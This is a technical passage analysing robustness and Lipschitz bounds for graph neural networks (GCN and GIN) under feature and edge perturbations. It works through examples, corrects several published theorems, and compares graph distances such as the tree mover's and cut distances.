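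Oono and Suzuki prove a general form of this damping for GCNs with ReLU. Let s be the largest spectral norm of any weight matrix, and let λ be the largest absolute eigenvalue of S apart from the eigenvalue 1. On a connected graph, they measure how far the node vectors are from a pattern in which each feature is proportional to √(1+d_v), so that nodes with equal degree have identical vectors. Each layer multiplies this distance by at most sλ. If sλ is below 1, the distance shrinks toward zero as layers are added, and nodes of equal degree become indistinguishable in the limit. This effect is called over-smoothing, and it can occur even when s is above 1. On the star, for example, λ is 0.5, so it occurs for any s below 2.

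The theorem describes a single input, but it also limits how an attack can change the output. The original and altered outputs both approach the pattern, so their difference does too, and nodes of equal degree move by nearly the same amount. The attacker may still shift all of them together and change many predictions. Averaging does not reduce this common shift, so the product of the weight norms remains the relevant limit.

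How quickly differences fade depends on the graph. On a complete graph λ is 0, and a single layer makes all node features identical. On a ring of 100 nodes λ is about 0.999, so the slowest-fading differences hardly shrink. *Analyzing the Effect of Embedding Norms and Singular Values to Oversmoothing* (2025) mistakenly restates the theorem with λ as the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of I − S. That value is 1 for the complete graph and about 0.001 for the ring, which would wrongly imply that differences fade faster on the ring.

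The result does not carry over directly to tanh. ReLU preserves the ratios between positive numbers, so it keeps node vectors in the pattern once they reach it. Tanh changes these ratios. For example, it maps √5 and √2, whose ratio is 1.58, to 0.98 and 0.89, whose ratio is 1.10. In *A Note on Over-Smoothing for Graph Neural Networks*, Cai and Wang (2020) study the same loss using what they call the Dirichlet energy, which is the sum of squared differences across edges from the proof for ‖S‖₂. They show that this energy converges to zero when the weights satisfy conditions set by the graph's eigenvalues.

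Larger weight norms can therefore counter over-smoothing by keeping nodes distinguishable in a deep GCN, but they also raise the limit on how much an attacker can change the output. Residual connections change this trade-off because each layer passes on its input as well as the averaged version. *Taming Gradient Oversmoothing and Expansion in Graph Neural Networks* (2024) reports experiments that used weight normalisation to cap each layer's Lipschitz bound at 4, 1 or 0.25. With caps of 1 and 0.25, test accuracy stayed fairly steady up to 512 layers. A 64-layer residual GCN with a cap of 0.25 reached 100% training accuracy on all three datasets tested, including Cora, and converged fastest.

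Such a cap helps training but may give little protection against an attacker. If it applies only to the weighted part of a residual layer, the whole layer can still stretch distances by a factor of 1 + 0.25, so the product bound over 64 layers is about 1.6 million.

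## Why a GIN is more sensitive to the same changes

The three steps that bound a GCN layer also bound a GIN layer, but two factors change. GIN's S = A + (1+ζ)I has no normalisation, so its spectral norm exceeds 1 on any graph with an edge when ζ is at least 0. Each layer's perceptron may also contain several weight matrices instead of one. For L layers with 1-Lipschitz activations and the same ζ throughout,

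‖change in output‖_F ≤ (product of all weight norms) · ‖S‖₂^L · ‖ΔX‖_F.

*On the Informativeness of Structural Stability Bounds for GNNs* proves that every linear map, including each one in a GIN's perceptron, multiplies the bound by its spectral norm. If every weight matrix has spectral norm 1.5, five GCN layers contribute a factor of about 7.6, while five GIN layers with two matrices each contribute about 58, not counting the graph's contribution.

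### The graph's factor

Adding (1+ζ)I to A raises every eigenvalue by 1+ζ. Since A has no negative entries, no eigenvalue is larger in absolute value than the largest one, λmax(A). For ζ of at least 0, this gives

‖S‖₂ = 1 + ζ + λmax(A).

The node degrees bound λmax from above and below. For any nonzero vector x, the ratio xᵀAx / ‖x‖² is at most λmax, so each choice of x gives a lower bound. Setting every entry to 1 gives the average degree. Setting the entry of a node with the maximum degree d to √d, its neighbours' entries to 1 and all others to 0 gives a ratio of at least √d. The largest row sum of A is d, and the spectral norm of a symmetric matrix never exceeds its largest row sum, so λmax is at most d.

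The table applies this to four graphs, with ζ = 0, two layers and the running example's weights of 3 and 2. The GCN's bound is 6 on all four.

| Graph | Average degree | Maximum degree | λmax(A) | ‖S‖₂ for GIN | GIN bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| star with 4 leaves | 1.6 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
| star with 100 leaves | 1.98 | 100 | 10 | 11 | 726 |
| ring of 5 nodes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
| complete graph of 5 nodes | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 150 |

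On the four-leaf star, 54 is the true Lipschitz constant with tanh and one feature per node. Multiplying (2, 1, 1, 1, 1) by S gives (6, 3, 3, 3, 3), so a tiny change in this direction triples in each layer, and the weights multiply it by another 6 in total.

The table also shows the effect of density. GIN's bound is much larger for the complete graph than for the ring, whereas the GCN's normalisation makes its bounds for the two graphs equal. Abbahaddou and colleagues argue that sparser graphs are more robust for the GCN, but their argument therefore fits GIN better. It needs a qualification even for GIN, because a sparse graph with one large hub can have a large λmax.

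*On the Informativeness of Structural Stability Bounds for GNNs* uses the maximum degree in place of λmax. This avoids an eigenvalue computation but can make the bound much looser. For the star with 100 leaves, it gives a norm of 101 instead of 11, and a two-layer bound of 61,206 instead of 726. The paper lists a maximum degree of 168 for Cora and 3 for MUTAG, a dataset of small molecules. With ζ = 0, the norm of S on Cora must lie between about 14 and 169, so two layers contribute a factor between about 195 and 28,561. For a MUTAG molecule that contains an atom of degree 3, the two-layer factor is between about 7.5 and 16. Computing λmax is clearly worthwhile on a graph like Cora.

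A GIN also lacks the damping that reduces most other changes in a GCN. When one leaf's feature on the four-leaf star rises and another's falls by the same amount, each leaf keeps all of its own change in a GIN, compared with half in a GCN. With ten layers, weights of 1.5 and features near zero, this perturbation grows by a factor of 58 in a GIN, while in a GCN it shrinks to about 6% of its size.

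### From one leaf to the others

The node-to-node bound carries over as well, with GIN's S in place of the GCN's. With ζ = 0, the entry (S^L)_uv is then a plain count of the L-step walks from u to v, without the GCN's weights. On the four-leaf star with weights 3 and 2:

| Node changed | Node observed | GCN bound | GIN walks | GIN bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leaf | same leaf | 2.10 | 2 | 12 |
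| leaf | centre | 1.33 | 2 | 12 |
| leaf | another leaf | 0.60 | 1 | 6 |
| centre | centre | 2.64 | 5 | 30 |
| centre | any leaf | 1.33 | 2 | 12 |

In the GIN, an attacker who controls one leaf can change the five outputs, taken together, by at most 6 × √11 ≈ 19.9 times the change to that leaf, compared with 2.69 times in the GCN.

The gap widens as the hub gains leaves. On the star with 100 leaves, only one two-step walk still joins any two leaves, so in the GIN, changing one leaf can change each of the other 99 by up to six times as much. In the GCN that factor is 6/202 ≈ 0.03, because the walk passes through the hub and its weight includes a factor of 1/101. Over all nodes together, the limit for an attacker who changes one leaf is about 62 for the GIN and 1.6 for the GCN.

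### What sums distinguish

The sum that makes a GIN more sensitive also lets it count neighbours. The features of a node's neighbours form a multiset, a collection in which repeats matter. If red is written as (1, 0) and blue as (0, 1), the sum gives the number of neighbours of each colour, so different multisets always have different sums, while the mean gives only the proportions.

Different multisets can still have the same sum. For example, {1, 3} and {2, 2} both sum to 4. A perceptron in an earlier layer can prevent this by recoding the features, for instance turning 1, 2 and 3 into 1, 100 and 10,000. As long as a node has fewer than 100 neighbours, the digits of the sum then show how many neighbours have each feature, so {1, 3} becomes 10,001 and {2, 2} becomes 200. But a function that rises from 100 to 10,000 between inputs of 2 and 3 has a Lipschitz constant of at least 9,900. Dividing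 all the codes by 10,000 lowers this bound to 0.99, but a neighbour with feature 1 then adds only 0.0001 to the sum, and later layers need large weights to use it. The theorem of Xu and colleagues on GIN's power to separate graphs requires the outputs to differ but sets no minimum difference.

When the features of a node's d neighbours change, their sum moves d times as far as their mean. If every neighbour's features shift by the same vector of length r, the sum moves by d·r and the mean by r. If one neighbour changes from red to blue, the sum moves by √2 and the mean by √2/d. A layer that responds strongly to a real difference in one neighbour out of a hundred must respond just as strongly when an attacker fakes that difference.

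However, a layer can count the neighbours of each colour without using a sum. It could take the mean and append the node's degree as an extra feature. Multiplying the mean by the degree recovers the colour counts, so the pair separates the same coloured multisets as a sum does. An attacker who can change only features cannot change the degree, so such a layer would still react weakly to a single recoloured neighbour.

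### Walk counts in the representations

The walk counts that limit an attack also determine what the network can represent, and in one case the connection is exact. Suppose every node starts with the same feature vector x, and the perceptrons use ReLU without biases. Multiplying the input of such a perceptron by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. After L layers, node u's vector is therefore

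w_u · M(x),

where w_u is the sum of row u of S^L, and M applies the L perceptrons one after another. All the information about the graph is in the single number w_u. The same formula holds for a GCN, with the normalised walk sums ŵ_u in place of the counts.

M has a Lipschitz constant of at most the product of the weight norms, and M(0) = 0. The vectors of two nodes u and v in a GIN are therefore at most

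|w_u − w_v| · (product of all weight norms) · ‖x‖

apart. Nodes with equal walk counts get identical vectors, and nodes with similar counts can end up far apart only if the weights or the features are large. For two layers on the four-leaf star, the count is 13 at the centre and 7 at each leaf. The GCN's values are 1.33 and 0.87.

After two layers, every GIN count is 9 on a ring of five nodes and 25 on the complete graph of five nodes. The GCN's value is 1 on both, so a GCN of this kind, unlike the GIN, cannot tell the two graphs apart. But the count that lets the GIN distinguish the graphs also scales the effect of an attack. If an attacker increases all features by 1%, each node's output in the GIN moves by 0.01 · w_u · M(x), where w_u is the node's count, so it moves 25/9 times as far on the complete graph as on the ring.

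*Tree Mover's Distance* (2022) derives walk counts differently, from a distance between graphs that compares their nodes' computation trees. The tree of node v has v at its root, v's neighbours on the next level, their neighbours on the level after that, and so on. When only v's features change, the distance between the old and new graphs is at most the size of the change times a weighted sum of the widths of v's tree. Each width is the number of walks of a given length from v. For a leaf of the four-leaf star the first three widths are 1, 1 and 4, and for the centre they are 1, 4 and 4. Weighting them by 1, 2 and 1 gives 7 and 13, the two-layer counts above, because (A + I)² = I + 2A + A². The paper uses a normalised version of the distance for the GCN, which it treats as taking means in its layers and its readout.

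### Equal weights and equal functions

All these comparisons assume that the two networks have the same weights, but trained networks may have different ones. On a graph where every node has d neighbours, GIN's S with ζ = 0 is d + 1 times the GCN's. If the GIN has one weight matrix per layer, dividing each matrix by d + 1 and leaving any biases unchanged gives the same network as a GCN with the original weights, and the two bounds then agree. Smaller weights can therefore remove all of the GIN's extra sensitivity on such a graph.

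No single rescaling does this on graphs with unequal degrees. Weights small enough to limit the response at a hub with 100 leaves also weaken the response at nodes with one neighbour. The same problem arises when one set of weights is used for both sparse and dense graphs.

Ennadir and colleagues conclude from their bounds for edge changes that the GCN is more robust than the GIN. However, they are comparing upper bounds at equal weight norms, and in their experiments several defended GINs were more accurate under attack than the corresponding GCNs.

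### Batch normalisation and readout

GIN implementations commonly place batch normalisation between a perceptron's linear map and its activation. During training, this step subtracts each feature's mean over the current batch, divides by its standard deviation, then applies a learned scale g and a learned shift. At inference it uses stored statistics, so it multiplies each feature by a fixed number g/s and adds a fixed shift, where s is the stored standard deviation (with a small constant added to the variance to avoid division by zero). The shifts cancel in the difference between two outputs, so the step's Lipschitz constant is the largest |g|/s over all features. If a feature has g = 1 and s = 0.1, the step multiplies differences in that feature by 10.

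Multiplying this factor by the norm of the preceding weight matrix gives a valid bound, but merging the two steps into one matrix and taking its norm gives a tighter one. Suppose W multiplies one feature by 3 and another by 0.3, the stored deviations for those features are also 3 and 0.3, and g = 1. The separate factors are 3 and 1/0.3, so their product is 10. The merged matrix is the identity, which has norm 1.

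Weight norms alone are therefore a poor measure of sensitivity in a GIN with batch normalisation. Dividing W by 10 also divides the standard deviation by 10, so the network computes almost the same function. *On the Informativeness of Structural Stability Bounds for GNNs* excludes normalisation layers, and the GIN theorems of Abbahaddou and colleagues and of Ennadir and colleagues have no factor for them. Anyone who applies these results to a standard GIN should first merge the normalisation layers into the weights.

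Batch normalisation can also offset part of the graph's factor. If summing makes a feature three times as large at every node, s triples too, and dividing by s removes the growth. But each feature has a single s shared by all nodes, so the division cannot correct for the difference between a hub and a leaf.

For graph classification, the readout multiplies the bound by the same factor as in a GCN, √n for a sum and 1/√n for a mean. On the four-leaf star, the GIN's bound of 54 becomes about 121 with a sum and 24 with a mean. The true constant with a sum is about 115, slightly lower because the change that the layers amplify most differs slightly from the one that the readout amplifies most.

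If the attacker may change every node's features by r, then ‖ΔX‖_F is √n · r. With C as the bound for the layers, the output changes by at most n · C · r with a sum readout and C · r with a mean. A large molecule is therefore harder to protect than a small one under a sum readout, even when C is the same for both. The advantage of the sum is again that it can count, so unlike the mean, it can distinguish a graph from two separate copies of that graph.

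### A missing factor in Theorem 4 of the NoisyGNN paper

Two published theorems bound GIN's response to feature changes, and both have errors. The first comes from Ennadir and colleagues, whose defence, NoisyGNN, adds Gaussian noise to the node vectors. They measure an attack by how much it changes the probability distribution of the network's noisy output, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the noise has variance β and enters at the output, this divergence is the squared change in the output divided by 2β.

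For a two-layer GIN and a feature budget ε, their Theorem 4 limits the divergence to

(‖A‖ · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖ · ε)² / (2β).

The proof shows that ‖A‖ here means ‖S‖₂, the norm of A + (1+ζ)I. It correctly takes out one factor of ‖S‖₂ for the second layer, but it bounds the first layer's change by ‖W₁‖ · ε. The first layer also multiplies by S, so its bound needs another factor of ‖S‖₂, and the correct expression contains ‖S‖₂².

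The four-leaf star is a counterexample when ζ = 0, the activation is ReLU, all weights are 1 and all features are zero. Suppose an attacker adds ε times the unit vector (2, 1, 1, 1, 1)/√8 to the features. Every value stays positive, so ReLU has no effect. The change grows to 3ε after the first layer and 9ε after the second, but the proof bounds the output change by 3ε. The divergence is therefore 81ε²/(2β), which exceeds the claimed limit of 9ε²/(2β). The GCN half of the theorem still holds despite the same omission because its S has norm 1.

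A different argument from the one in the proof can justify the GIN formula when the noise enters between the two layers, which the paper's general model also allows. Further processing can never increase the KL divergence between two distributions, so it is enough to bound the change at the point where the noise enters. That change is at most ‖S‖₂ · ‖W₁‖ · ε. This bound has no factor of ‖W₂‖, so the printed formula is valid whenever ‖W₂‖ is at least 1.

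### Theorem 4.3 does not shrink with the attack

Abbahaddou and colleagues give the second bound. For L GIN layers with ζ = 0, maximum degree Δ and features of size below B, their Theorem 4.3 limits the largest change at any node to

‖W₁‖_∞ · … · ‖W_L‖_∞ · (B · L · Δ + ε),

before converting it into a probability statement. A Lipschitz bound must go to zero with ε, because an attacker who changes nothing cannot move the output. Here the term B · L · Δ remains. With weights of 3 and 2 on the four-leaf star and B = 1, the formula still allows a change of 48 when ε = 0. With tanh, no output could move by more than 2 under any attack.

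The term arises because, at each layer, the proof keeps the change at node u but replaces the change at each neighbour with B, a limit on the size of the node vectors. The proof therefore doesn't use the fact that the neighbours' changes are also small when ε is small.

The meaning of B also shifts between the theorem and its proof. In the theorem, B limits only the input features, and under that reading the bound can be too small. For example, in a three-layer network on the four-leaf star, with ReLU and weights of 1, raising all features from 0 to ε moves the centre by 41ε. B need only be slightly above √5 · ε, which gives a bound of about 27.8ε.

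In the proof, B limits the node vectors in every layer, including the last, so any two outputs of a node differ by at most 2B, whatever the attacker does. The proof assumes weight norms of at least 1 after the first layer. If the first layer's norm is also at least 1, the theorem's bound exceeds 2B for every GIN with two or more layers on a graph with an edge. *On the Informativeness of Structural Stability Bounds for GNNs* calls a bound informative only if it is smaller than a limit that holds for any perturbation. That paper applies the test to edge changes, but Theorem 4.3 would also fail it under these conditions.

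Abbahaddou's thesis, *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (defended in July 2025), restates the theorem without correction. An appendix to the original paper does outline a bound of the right form for graph networks in general: a constant times the product of the weight norms times the size of the change. The appendix doesn't specify the constant, which for a GIN has to include the graph's factor.

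The row-sum argument from the GCN supplies an explicit replacement. If the attacker can change each node's features by at most ε, then

largest change at any node ≤ ε · ‖W₁‖₂ · … · ‖W_L‖₂ · max w_u,

where max w_u is the largest row sum of S^L and is at most (1 + ζ + Δ)^L. On the four-leaf star with weights 3 and 2, the walk count gives 6 × 13 = 78ε, and the simpler version with the maximum degree gives 150ε.

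## How far the output moves when edges change

When an attacker adds or deletes edges, both runs start from the same features X, but every layer multiplies by a different matrix: S in the original run and S′ in the altered one. Let H and H′ be the node vectors that enter a layer in the two runs. Adding and subtracting SH′ splits the difference in two:

SH − S′H′ = S(H − H′) + (S − S′)H′.

The term S(H − H′) carries up the difference from the layer below, as in a feature attack. The term (S − S′)H′ is a new difference that the layer itself creates. Its size depends on how large the node vectors are, not on how far apart they are. With ΔS = S′ − S and a 1-Lipschitz activation,

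‖change out‖_F ≤ ‖W‖₂ · (‖S‖₂ · ‖change in‖_F + ‖ΔS‖₂ · ‖H′‖_F).

### Adding up the layers

The inequality is useful only with a bound on ‖H′‖_F. If φ(0) = 0 and the network has no biases, an all-zero input gives an all-zero output, so each layer multiplies the size of the node vectors by at most ‖S′‖₂ · ‖W‖₂.

In a GCN, S and S′ both have norm 1. After k layers the node vectors have size at most ‖X‖_F times the first k weight norms. The next layer turns this into a new difference by multiplying it by ‖ΔS‖₂ and its own weight norm, and the layers above multiply that difference by the remaining weight norms. Every layer therefore contributes the same amount. If P is the product of all weight norms, L layers give

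GCN: ‖change in output‖_F ≤ L · P · ‖X‖_F · ‖ΔS‖₂.

In a GIN, the layers below the new difference also multiply by ‖S′‖₂, and those above it by ‖S‖₂:

GIN: ‖change in output‖_F ≤ P · ‖X‖_F · ‖ΔS‖₂ · (‖S‖₂^(L−1) + ‖S‖₂^(L−2) · ‖S′‖₂ + … + ‖S′‖₂^(L−1)).

The bracket has L terms, so it is at most L times the (L − 1)th power of the larger norm. The self-loop term (1+ζ)I cancels in the difference, so ΔS is the change in A.

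For the running example, delete the edge between the centre and leaf 4 of the star. ΔS then has norm 1 in the GIN and 0.664 in the GCN. With two layers and weights 3 and 2, as multiples of ‖X‖_F:

| | GCN | GIN |
|---|---|---|
| ‖ΔS‖₂ | 0.664 | 1 |
| Bound on the output change | 7.97 | 34.4 |
| Largest change for tiny features, with tanh | 4.61 | 20.9 |

In the last row, the output is close to 6S²X and the change is close to 6(S′² − S²)X because tanh is almost linear near zero.

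When an attack on a GIN only deletes edges, a node-by-node version of the argument closes the gap. Let x be the list of the lengths of the nodes' feature vectors. Tracking lengths instead of the total size, as in the node-to-node bounds for feature changes, gives a sum of products of S, S − S′ and S′. None of these matrices has a negative entry, and the sum collapses to

change at each node ≤ P · (the node's entry of (S^L − S′^L)x).

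With ζ = 0, the entries of S^L − S′^L count the walks that the deletion removes. On the star, the deletion removes 12 of the 41 two-step walks. Six of these start at leaf 4, three start at the centre, and one starts at each of the other three leaves. The spectral norm of the difference is about 3.48, which gives a bound of 6 × 3.48 ≈ 20.9 times ‖X‖_F and matches the last row of the table. In a GCN, the deletion lowers some entries of S and raises others, so the sum does not simplify in the same way.

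Flipping one edge in a GIN affects only nodes within L − 1 steps of one of the edge's ends. In a GCN the effect reaches one step further, because the new degrees change the weights of the neighbouring edges. The factor ‖X‖_F can also be restricted to the features of nodes within L steps of the flipped edge. Abbahaddou and colleagues interpret the factor ‖X‖ in their own bound as a sign that larger graphs are less robust, since they offer more targets. This interpretation is reasonable if the attacker's number of flips grows with the graph, but adding distant nodes does not make a single flip more harmful.

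The GCN outputs before and after the edge change each have size at most P · ‖X‖_F, so they differ by at most 2P · ‖X‖_F. The GCN bound improves on this limit only if L · ‖ΔS‖₂ is below 2. For the deleted leaf edge, this product is 1.99 with three layers and exceeds 2 with four.

### Biases and bounded activations

Without the assumption φ(0) = 0, the bound can be false. Take the GCN on the star with sigmoid activations, weights of 1 and all features equal to 0. The bound is 0 because ‖X‖_F = 0. However, the first layer outputs 0.5 at every node, and the second layer multiplies these values by S or S′, so deleting the edge moves leaf 4's output from 0.601 to 0.622. A bias has the same effect even with tanh, because the first layer then outputs tanh(b) instead of 0.

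A proof can allow for this by adding a term to the bound. With a bias vector b, each GCN layer's output has size at most ‖W‖₂ times the size of its input, plus √n times the length of φ(b). Rauchwerger and Levie (2026) do this for a general class of networks in *A Note on Graphon-Signal Analysis of Graph Neural Networks*. They limit the value that each learned function takes at zero, and their constants depend on that limit.

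Tanh offers another way out, because its outputs lie between −1 and 1. If a hidden layer has d features per node, its node vectors have size at most √(nd), whatever the biases and the earlier weights. For a two-layer GCN this gives

‖change in output‖_F ≤ ‖ΔS‖₂ · (P · ‖X‖_F + ‖W₂‖₂ · √(nd)).

On the star with one feature per node, the right-hand side is about 3.99‖X‖_F + 2.97, compared with 7.97‖X‖_F before, so the new bound is smaller once ‖X‖_F exceeds about 0.75. If the last layer also applies tanh, the new bound doesn't help, because two outputs can be at most 2√5 ≈ 4.47 apart and both bounds already exceed that when ‖X‖_F is 0.75. But a classifier's last layer usually has no activation. The outputs can then be up to 8.94 apart, and the new bound is smaller than both this limit and the earlier bound for ‖X‖_F between about 0.75 and 1.5.

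### The two published theorems

Ennadir and colleagues prove the two-layer case in Theorem 3 of the NoisyGNN paper. Before they convert it into a KL divergence, their limit on the distance between outputs is

- 2 · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖X‖ · ε for the GCN, and
- ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖X‖ · ε · (2‖S‖ + ε) for the GIN.

The GCN formula is the bound derived above with L = 2 and ε in place of ‖ΔS‖₂. The GIN formula also matches the derived bound once ‖S′‖₂ is replaced by its upper limit, ‖S‖₂ + ε. That replacement loosens the bound when the attacker deletes edges, since deletions never increase the norm. On the star, it raises the bound from 34.4‖X‖ to 42‖X‖.

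The theorem as printed has ‖A‖ where the proof has the norm of A + (1+ζ)I, which makes the printed bound false. For example, a two-layer GIN with ζ = 0, ReLU and weights of 1 outputs 1 at each of two isolated nodes with feature 1. Joining the nodes raises both outputs to 4, a change of 3‖X‖. Since ‖A‖ = 0 and ε = 1, the printed bound is only ‖X‖, while the bound in the proof is exactly 3‖X‖.

The theorem also needs a different norm for X. Ennadir and colleagues define ‖·‖ as the spectral norm for matrices, but an activation that never increases the Frobenius distance between two matrices can still increase the spectral distance. For example, ReLU turns the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose spectral norm is 1.41, into the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), whose spectral norm is 1.62. The argument works if ‖X‖ is the Frobenius norm, and the edge theorem of Abbahaddou and colleagues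 needs the same correction.

That theorem, their Theorem 4.2, covers GCNs of any depth. Apart from its conversion into a probability, it limits the output change to

P · ‖X‖ · ε · (1 + L · P).

The weight norms appear twice in the bound. To limit the size of the node vectors in a hidden layer, the proof uses the product of all L weight norms, although only the layers below can have enlarged those vectors. The resulting bound is P + 1/L times L · P · ‖X‖ · ε. For the star with weights 3 and 2, this factor is 6.5, and the bound rises from 7.97 to 51.8 times ‖X‖. For ten layers with norms of 1.5, the factor is about 58.

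Using the full product is valid only if the extra factors are at least 1. The proof therefore assumes that every weight norm after the first layer is at least 1, but the theorem omits this assumption. The last step of the proof needs it for the first layer too. With weights of 0.05 and 1 on the star, deleting the leaf's edge can move the output of a GCN with tanh by 0.0384‖X‖ when the features are tiny, while the formula gives a bound of only 0.0365‖X‖. The violation is small, but robust training aims for small weight norms. The bound with a single P doesn't need the assumption.

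Neither paper states that φ(0) = 0, although both proofs use it to limit the hidden vectors. Their common example, tanh, satisfies it.

### Counting flips and measuring matrices

An attacker's budget is usually a number of edges, while the theorems use the norm of a matrix. Abbahaddou and colleagues write that for graphs without features their distance, the spectral norm of the change in A, aligns with edit distance, which counts the edges that must change to turn one graph into another. The two can be far apart:

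| Flips | Number of flips | Spectral norm of the change in A |
|---|---|---|
| one edge | 1 | 1 |
| no two flips share a node | 100 | 1 |
| all flips at one node | 100 | 10 |
| joining 15 unconnected nodes completely | 105 | 14 |

A budget just above 1 therefore lets the attacker flip up to 1,354 edges on Cora, one for each pair when its 2,708 nodes are split into separate pairs, while a budget just below 1 permits no flips. The Frobenius norm would depend only on the number of flips, since k flips always give √(2k). In their experiments, Ennadir and colleagues set the budget at 5% or 10% of edges. Their version of Cora has 5,208 edges, so 5% is about 260 flips, whose spectral norm can range from 1 to about 22.

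Both papers also define the distance as the smallest value over all renumberings of the nodes. If an attacker rewires the star so that a leaf becomes the new centre, the unlabelled graph is still the same star, so the distance between the two structures is 0. But each node keeps its own features, so the outputs change. The theorems therefore hold only if the distance is computed without renumbering, which is how the proofs compare the two matrices.

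A further gap affects only the GCN. Ennadir and colleagues define the budget on A, but their GCN proof replaces the norm of the change in the normalised matrix with the same ε without justification. Abbahaddou and colleagues allow the distance to use "some other graph shift operator" in place of A, and their proof assumes that the attacker edits the normalised matrix. This makes the proof consistent, but the budget no longer limits edge changes directly.

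For a single edge flip, ‖ΔS‖₂ never exceeds ‖ΔA‖₂, which is always 1, so the substitution is safe. Adding an edge between u and v changes a GCN's S in two ways. It multiplies the rows and columns of u and v by √((1+d)/(2+d)), where d is the node's old degree, and it inserts an entry for the new edge. If both nodes already have a neighbour, the scaling changes S by at most 0.37 in norm and the new entry by at most 1/3, so ‖ΔS‖₂ is at most 0.70. If either node is isolated, ‖ΔS‖₂ can be larger, with a maximum of exactly 1 when both are. Deleting an edge reverses these changes, so the same bounds apply.

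For k flips, applying this result one flip at a time shows only that ‖ΔS‖₂ is at most k, while the change in A may have norm 1. The published proofs do not close this gap, so computing ‖ΔS‖₂ for the flips in question is safer.

If both ends of the new edge already have at least nine neighbours, the same calculation gives ‖ΔS‖₂ ≤ 0.18. Flips between well-connected nodes therefore barely alter the GCN, and the edges of nodes with few neighbours matter most. The calculation is simpler when a rewiring preserves degrees, for example when an attacker replaces edges a–b and c–d by a–c and b–d. Only the entries of these four edges then change, so if all four nodes have at least d neighbours, ‖ΔS‖₂ is at most 2/(d+1), or 0.1 for d = 19.

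These limits carry over to graph filters. The split at the start of this section, applied without weights or activations, shows that S^k changes by at most k · ‖ΔS‖₂. A filter a₀I + a₁S + a₂S² + … therefore changes by at most (|a₁| + 2|a₂| + 3|a₃| + …) · ‖ΔS‖₂, so filters that put much weight on high powers are the least stable. In *Graph Neural Networks Are Not Continuous Across Graph Resolutions*, Koke, Shen and colleagues (2026) credit Kenlay and co-authors (2021) with establishing stability under rewiring, and list similar results for small changes in edge weights.

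### Distances between computation trees

Every bound so far compares two matrices on the same numbered nodes. Distances between whole graphs do not require shared nodes and can compare graphs of different sizes. Each distance defines a small change differently.

The tree mover's distance compares the computation trees of the two graphs' nodes. Deleting an edge removes a branch from some tree for each walk it destroys. This distance therefore suits GIN-type networks, whose output depends on the same walks. A change is small if it leaves most trees nearly intact down to depth L. Deleting an edge at a hub is a large change because the edge appears in many trees.

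*A Graphop Analysis of Graph Neural Networks on Sparse Graphs* (Amran, Gilat and Levie, 2026) uses a related distance, the DIDM-mover's distance, for graphs of every size. It compares the graphs' distributions of computation trees, giving each of a graph's n nodes weight 1/n. If a flip alters the trees of ten nodes in a graph of a million, the distance is tiny. This suits the paper's networks, which average over all nodes in the readout, but a small distance does not guarantee a correct label for any one of those ten nodes.

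In their strongest result, Amran and colleagues prove that GIN-type networks are Lipschitz in another distance, the action metric. This metric compares graphs by multiplying each adjacency matrix by every possible assignment of numbers between −1 and 1 to the nodes, then comparing the resulting distributions of inputs, outputs and features. The Lipschitz constant depends on the number of layers, a bound on the Lipschitz constants of the learned functions, and a bound r on the row sums of the adjacency matrix.

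For plain sums, r is the maximum degree, so the theorem gives no single constant that covers graphs of unbounded degree. The GCN's normalisation does not remove the problem, because the row sum at the hub of a star graph keeps growing as the graph gains leaves. Amran and colleagues conjecture that without a limit of this kind, even a weaker form of continuity fails.

The action metric also separates some graphs that no such network can distinguish. In a ring of six nodes and in two separate triangles, every node has the same computation tree if all features are equal, so a GIN produces the same output for both graphs. The action metric between them is positive because assigning 1 to the nodes of one triangle and −1 to those of the other gives a vector whose values all double when multiplied by A, and no assignment of three 1s and three −1s does this on the ring.

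In the DIDM-mover's distance those two graphs coincide, but the guarantee is weaker. Amran and colleagues prove uniform equicontinuity, which means that for any tolerance, graphs that are close enough give outputs within that tolerance for every network in the class. The output need not move in proportion to the distance, so this gives no Lipschitz constant and no explicit limit on how far an attack can move the output. It is enough to prove what they want, that networks in this class generalise from training graphs to new ones. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) uses computation trees in a similar way to prove that a network trained on suitable small graphs can approximate an algorithm on graphs of any size. The proof needs a finite set of training graphs that comes close to every possible input, so the distance must not separate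 graphs too finely.

### The cut distance on dense graphs

The cut distance measures differences in edge density. The adjacency matrix of a graph with n nodes becomes a pattern on a square with sides of length 1, where each entry covers an area of 1/n². The first term of the distance is the largest difference between the two graphs in the total weight of edges connecting any two groups of nodes, with the nodes numbered to make this difference as small as possible. A second term compares the features in the same way. Rauchwerger and Levie prove that message-passing networks with a readout are Lipschitz in this distance, extending a 2023 theorem by Levie that covered only networks without one.

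The theorem applies to networks that divide each node's sum by n, the number of nodes in the whole graph, which neither the GCN nor the GIN does. Under the cut distance, flipping one edge changes the graph by at most 2/n², which is 0.08 on the five-node star and about 0.0000003 on Cora. Deleting all 5,208 of Cora's edges would change it by about 0.0014. Amran and colleagues point out that dividing by n makes the aggregated features of every sparse graph close to zero. The network therefore hardly uses the edges, so a Lipschitz bound in this distance is easy to satisfy on such a graph.

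On dense graphs, the cut distance is more informative than the edit distance. Two large random graphs with the same number of nodes, where each pair of nodes is joined with probability 1/2, disagree on about half of all pairs, so their edit distance is very large. But a sampling theorem by Rauchwerger and Levie implies that their expected cut distance goes to zero as the graphs grow, and the network's outputs on them converge as well. A change is small in cut distance if it preserves the edge densities between large groups of nodes, however many individual edges it flips.

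### Where continuity fails

Koke and colleagues exhibit a natural sense of "similar" in which GCNs and GINs are not continuous. Their test uses QM7, a dataset of small organic molecules in which the weight of an edge grows as two atoms get closer. They made a coarse copy of each molecule by merging every hydrogen atom into the nearest heavier atom, trained networks to predict the molecule's energy on one version, and tested them on both. The errors, in kcal/mol, were:

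| | Trained and tested on fine graphs | Trained on fine, tested on coarse | Trained and tested on coarse graphs | Trained on coarse, tested on fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 63.6 | 136.7 | 63.6 | 138.1 |
| GIN | 17 | 658.4 | 38.3 | 1,835.4 |

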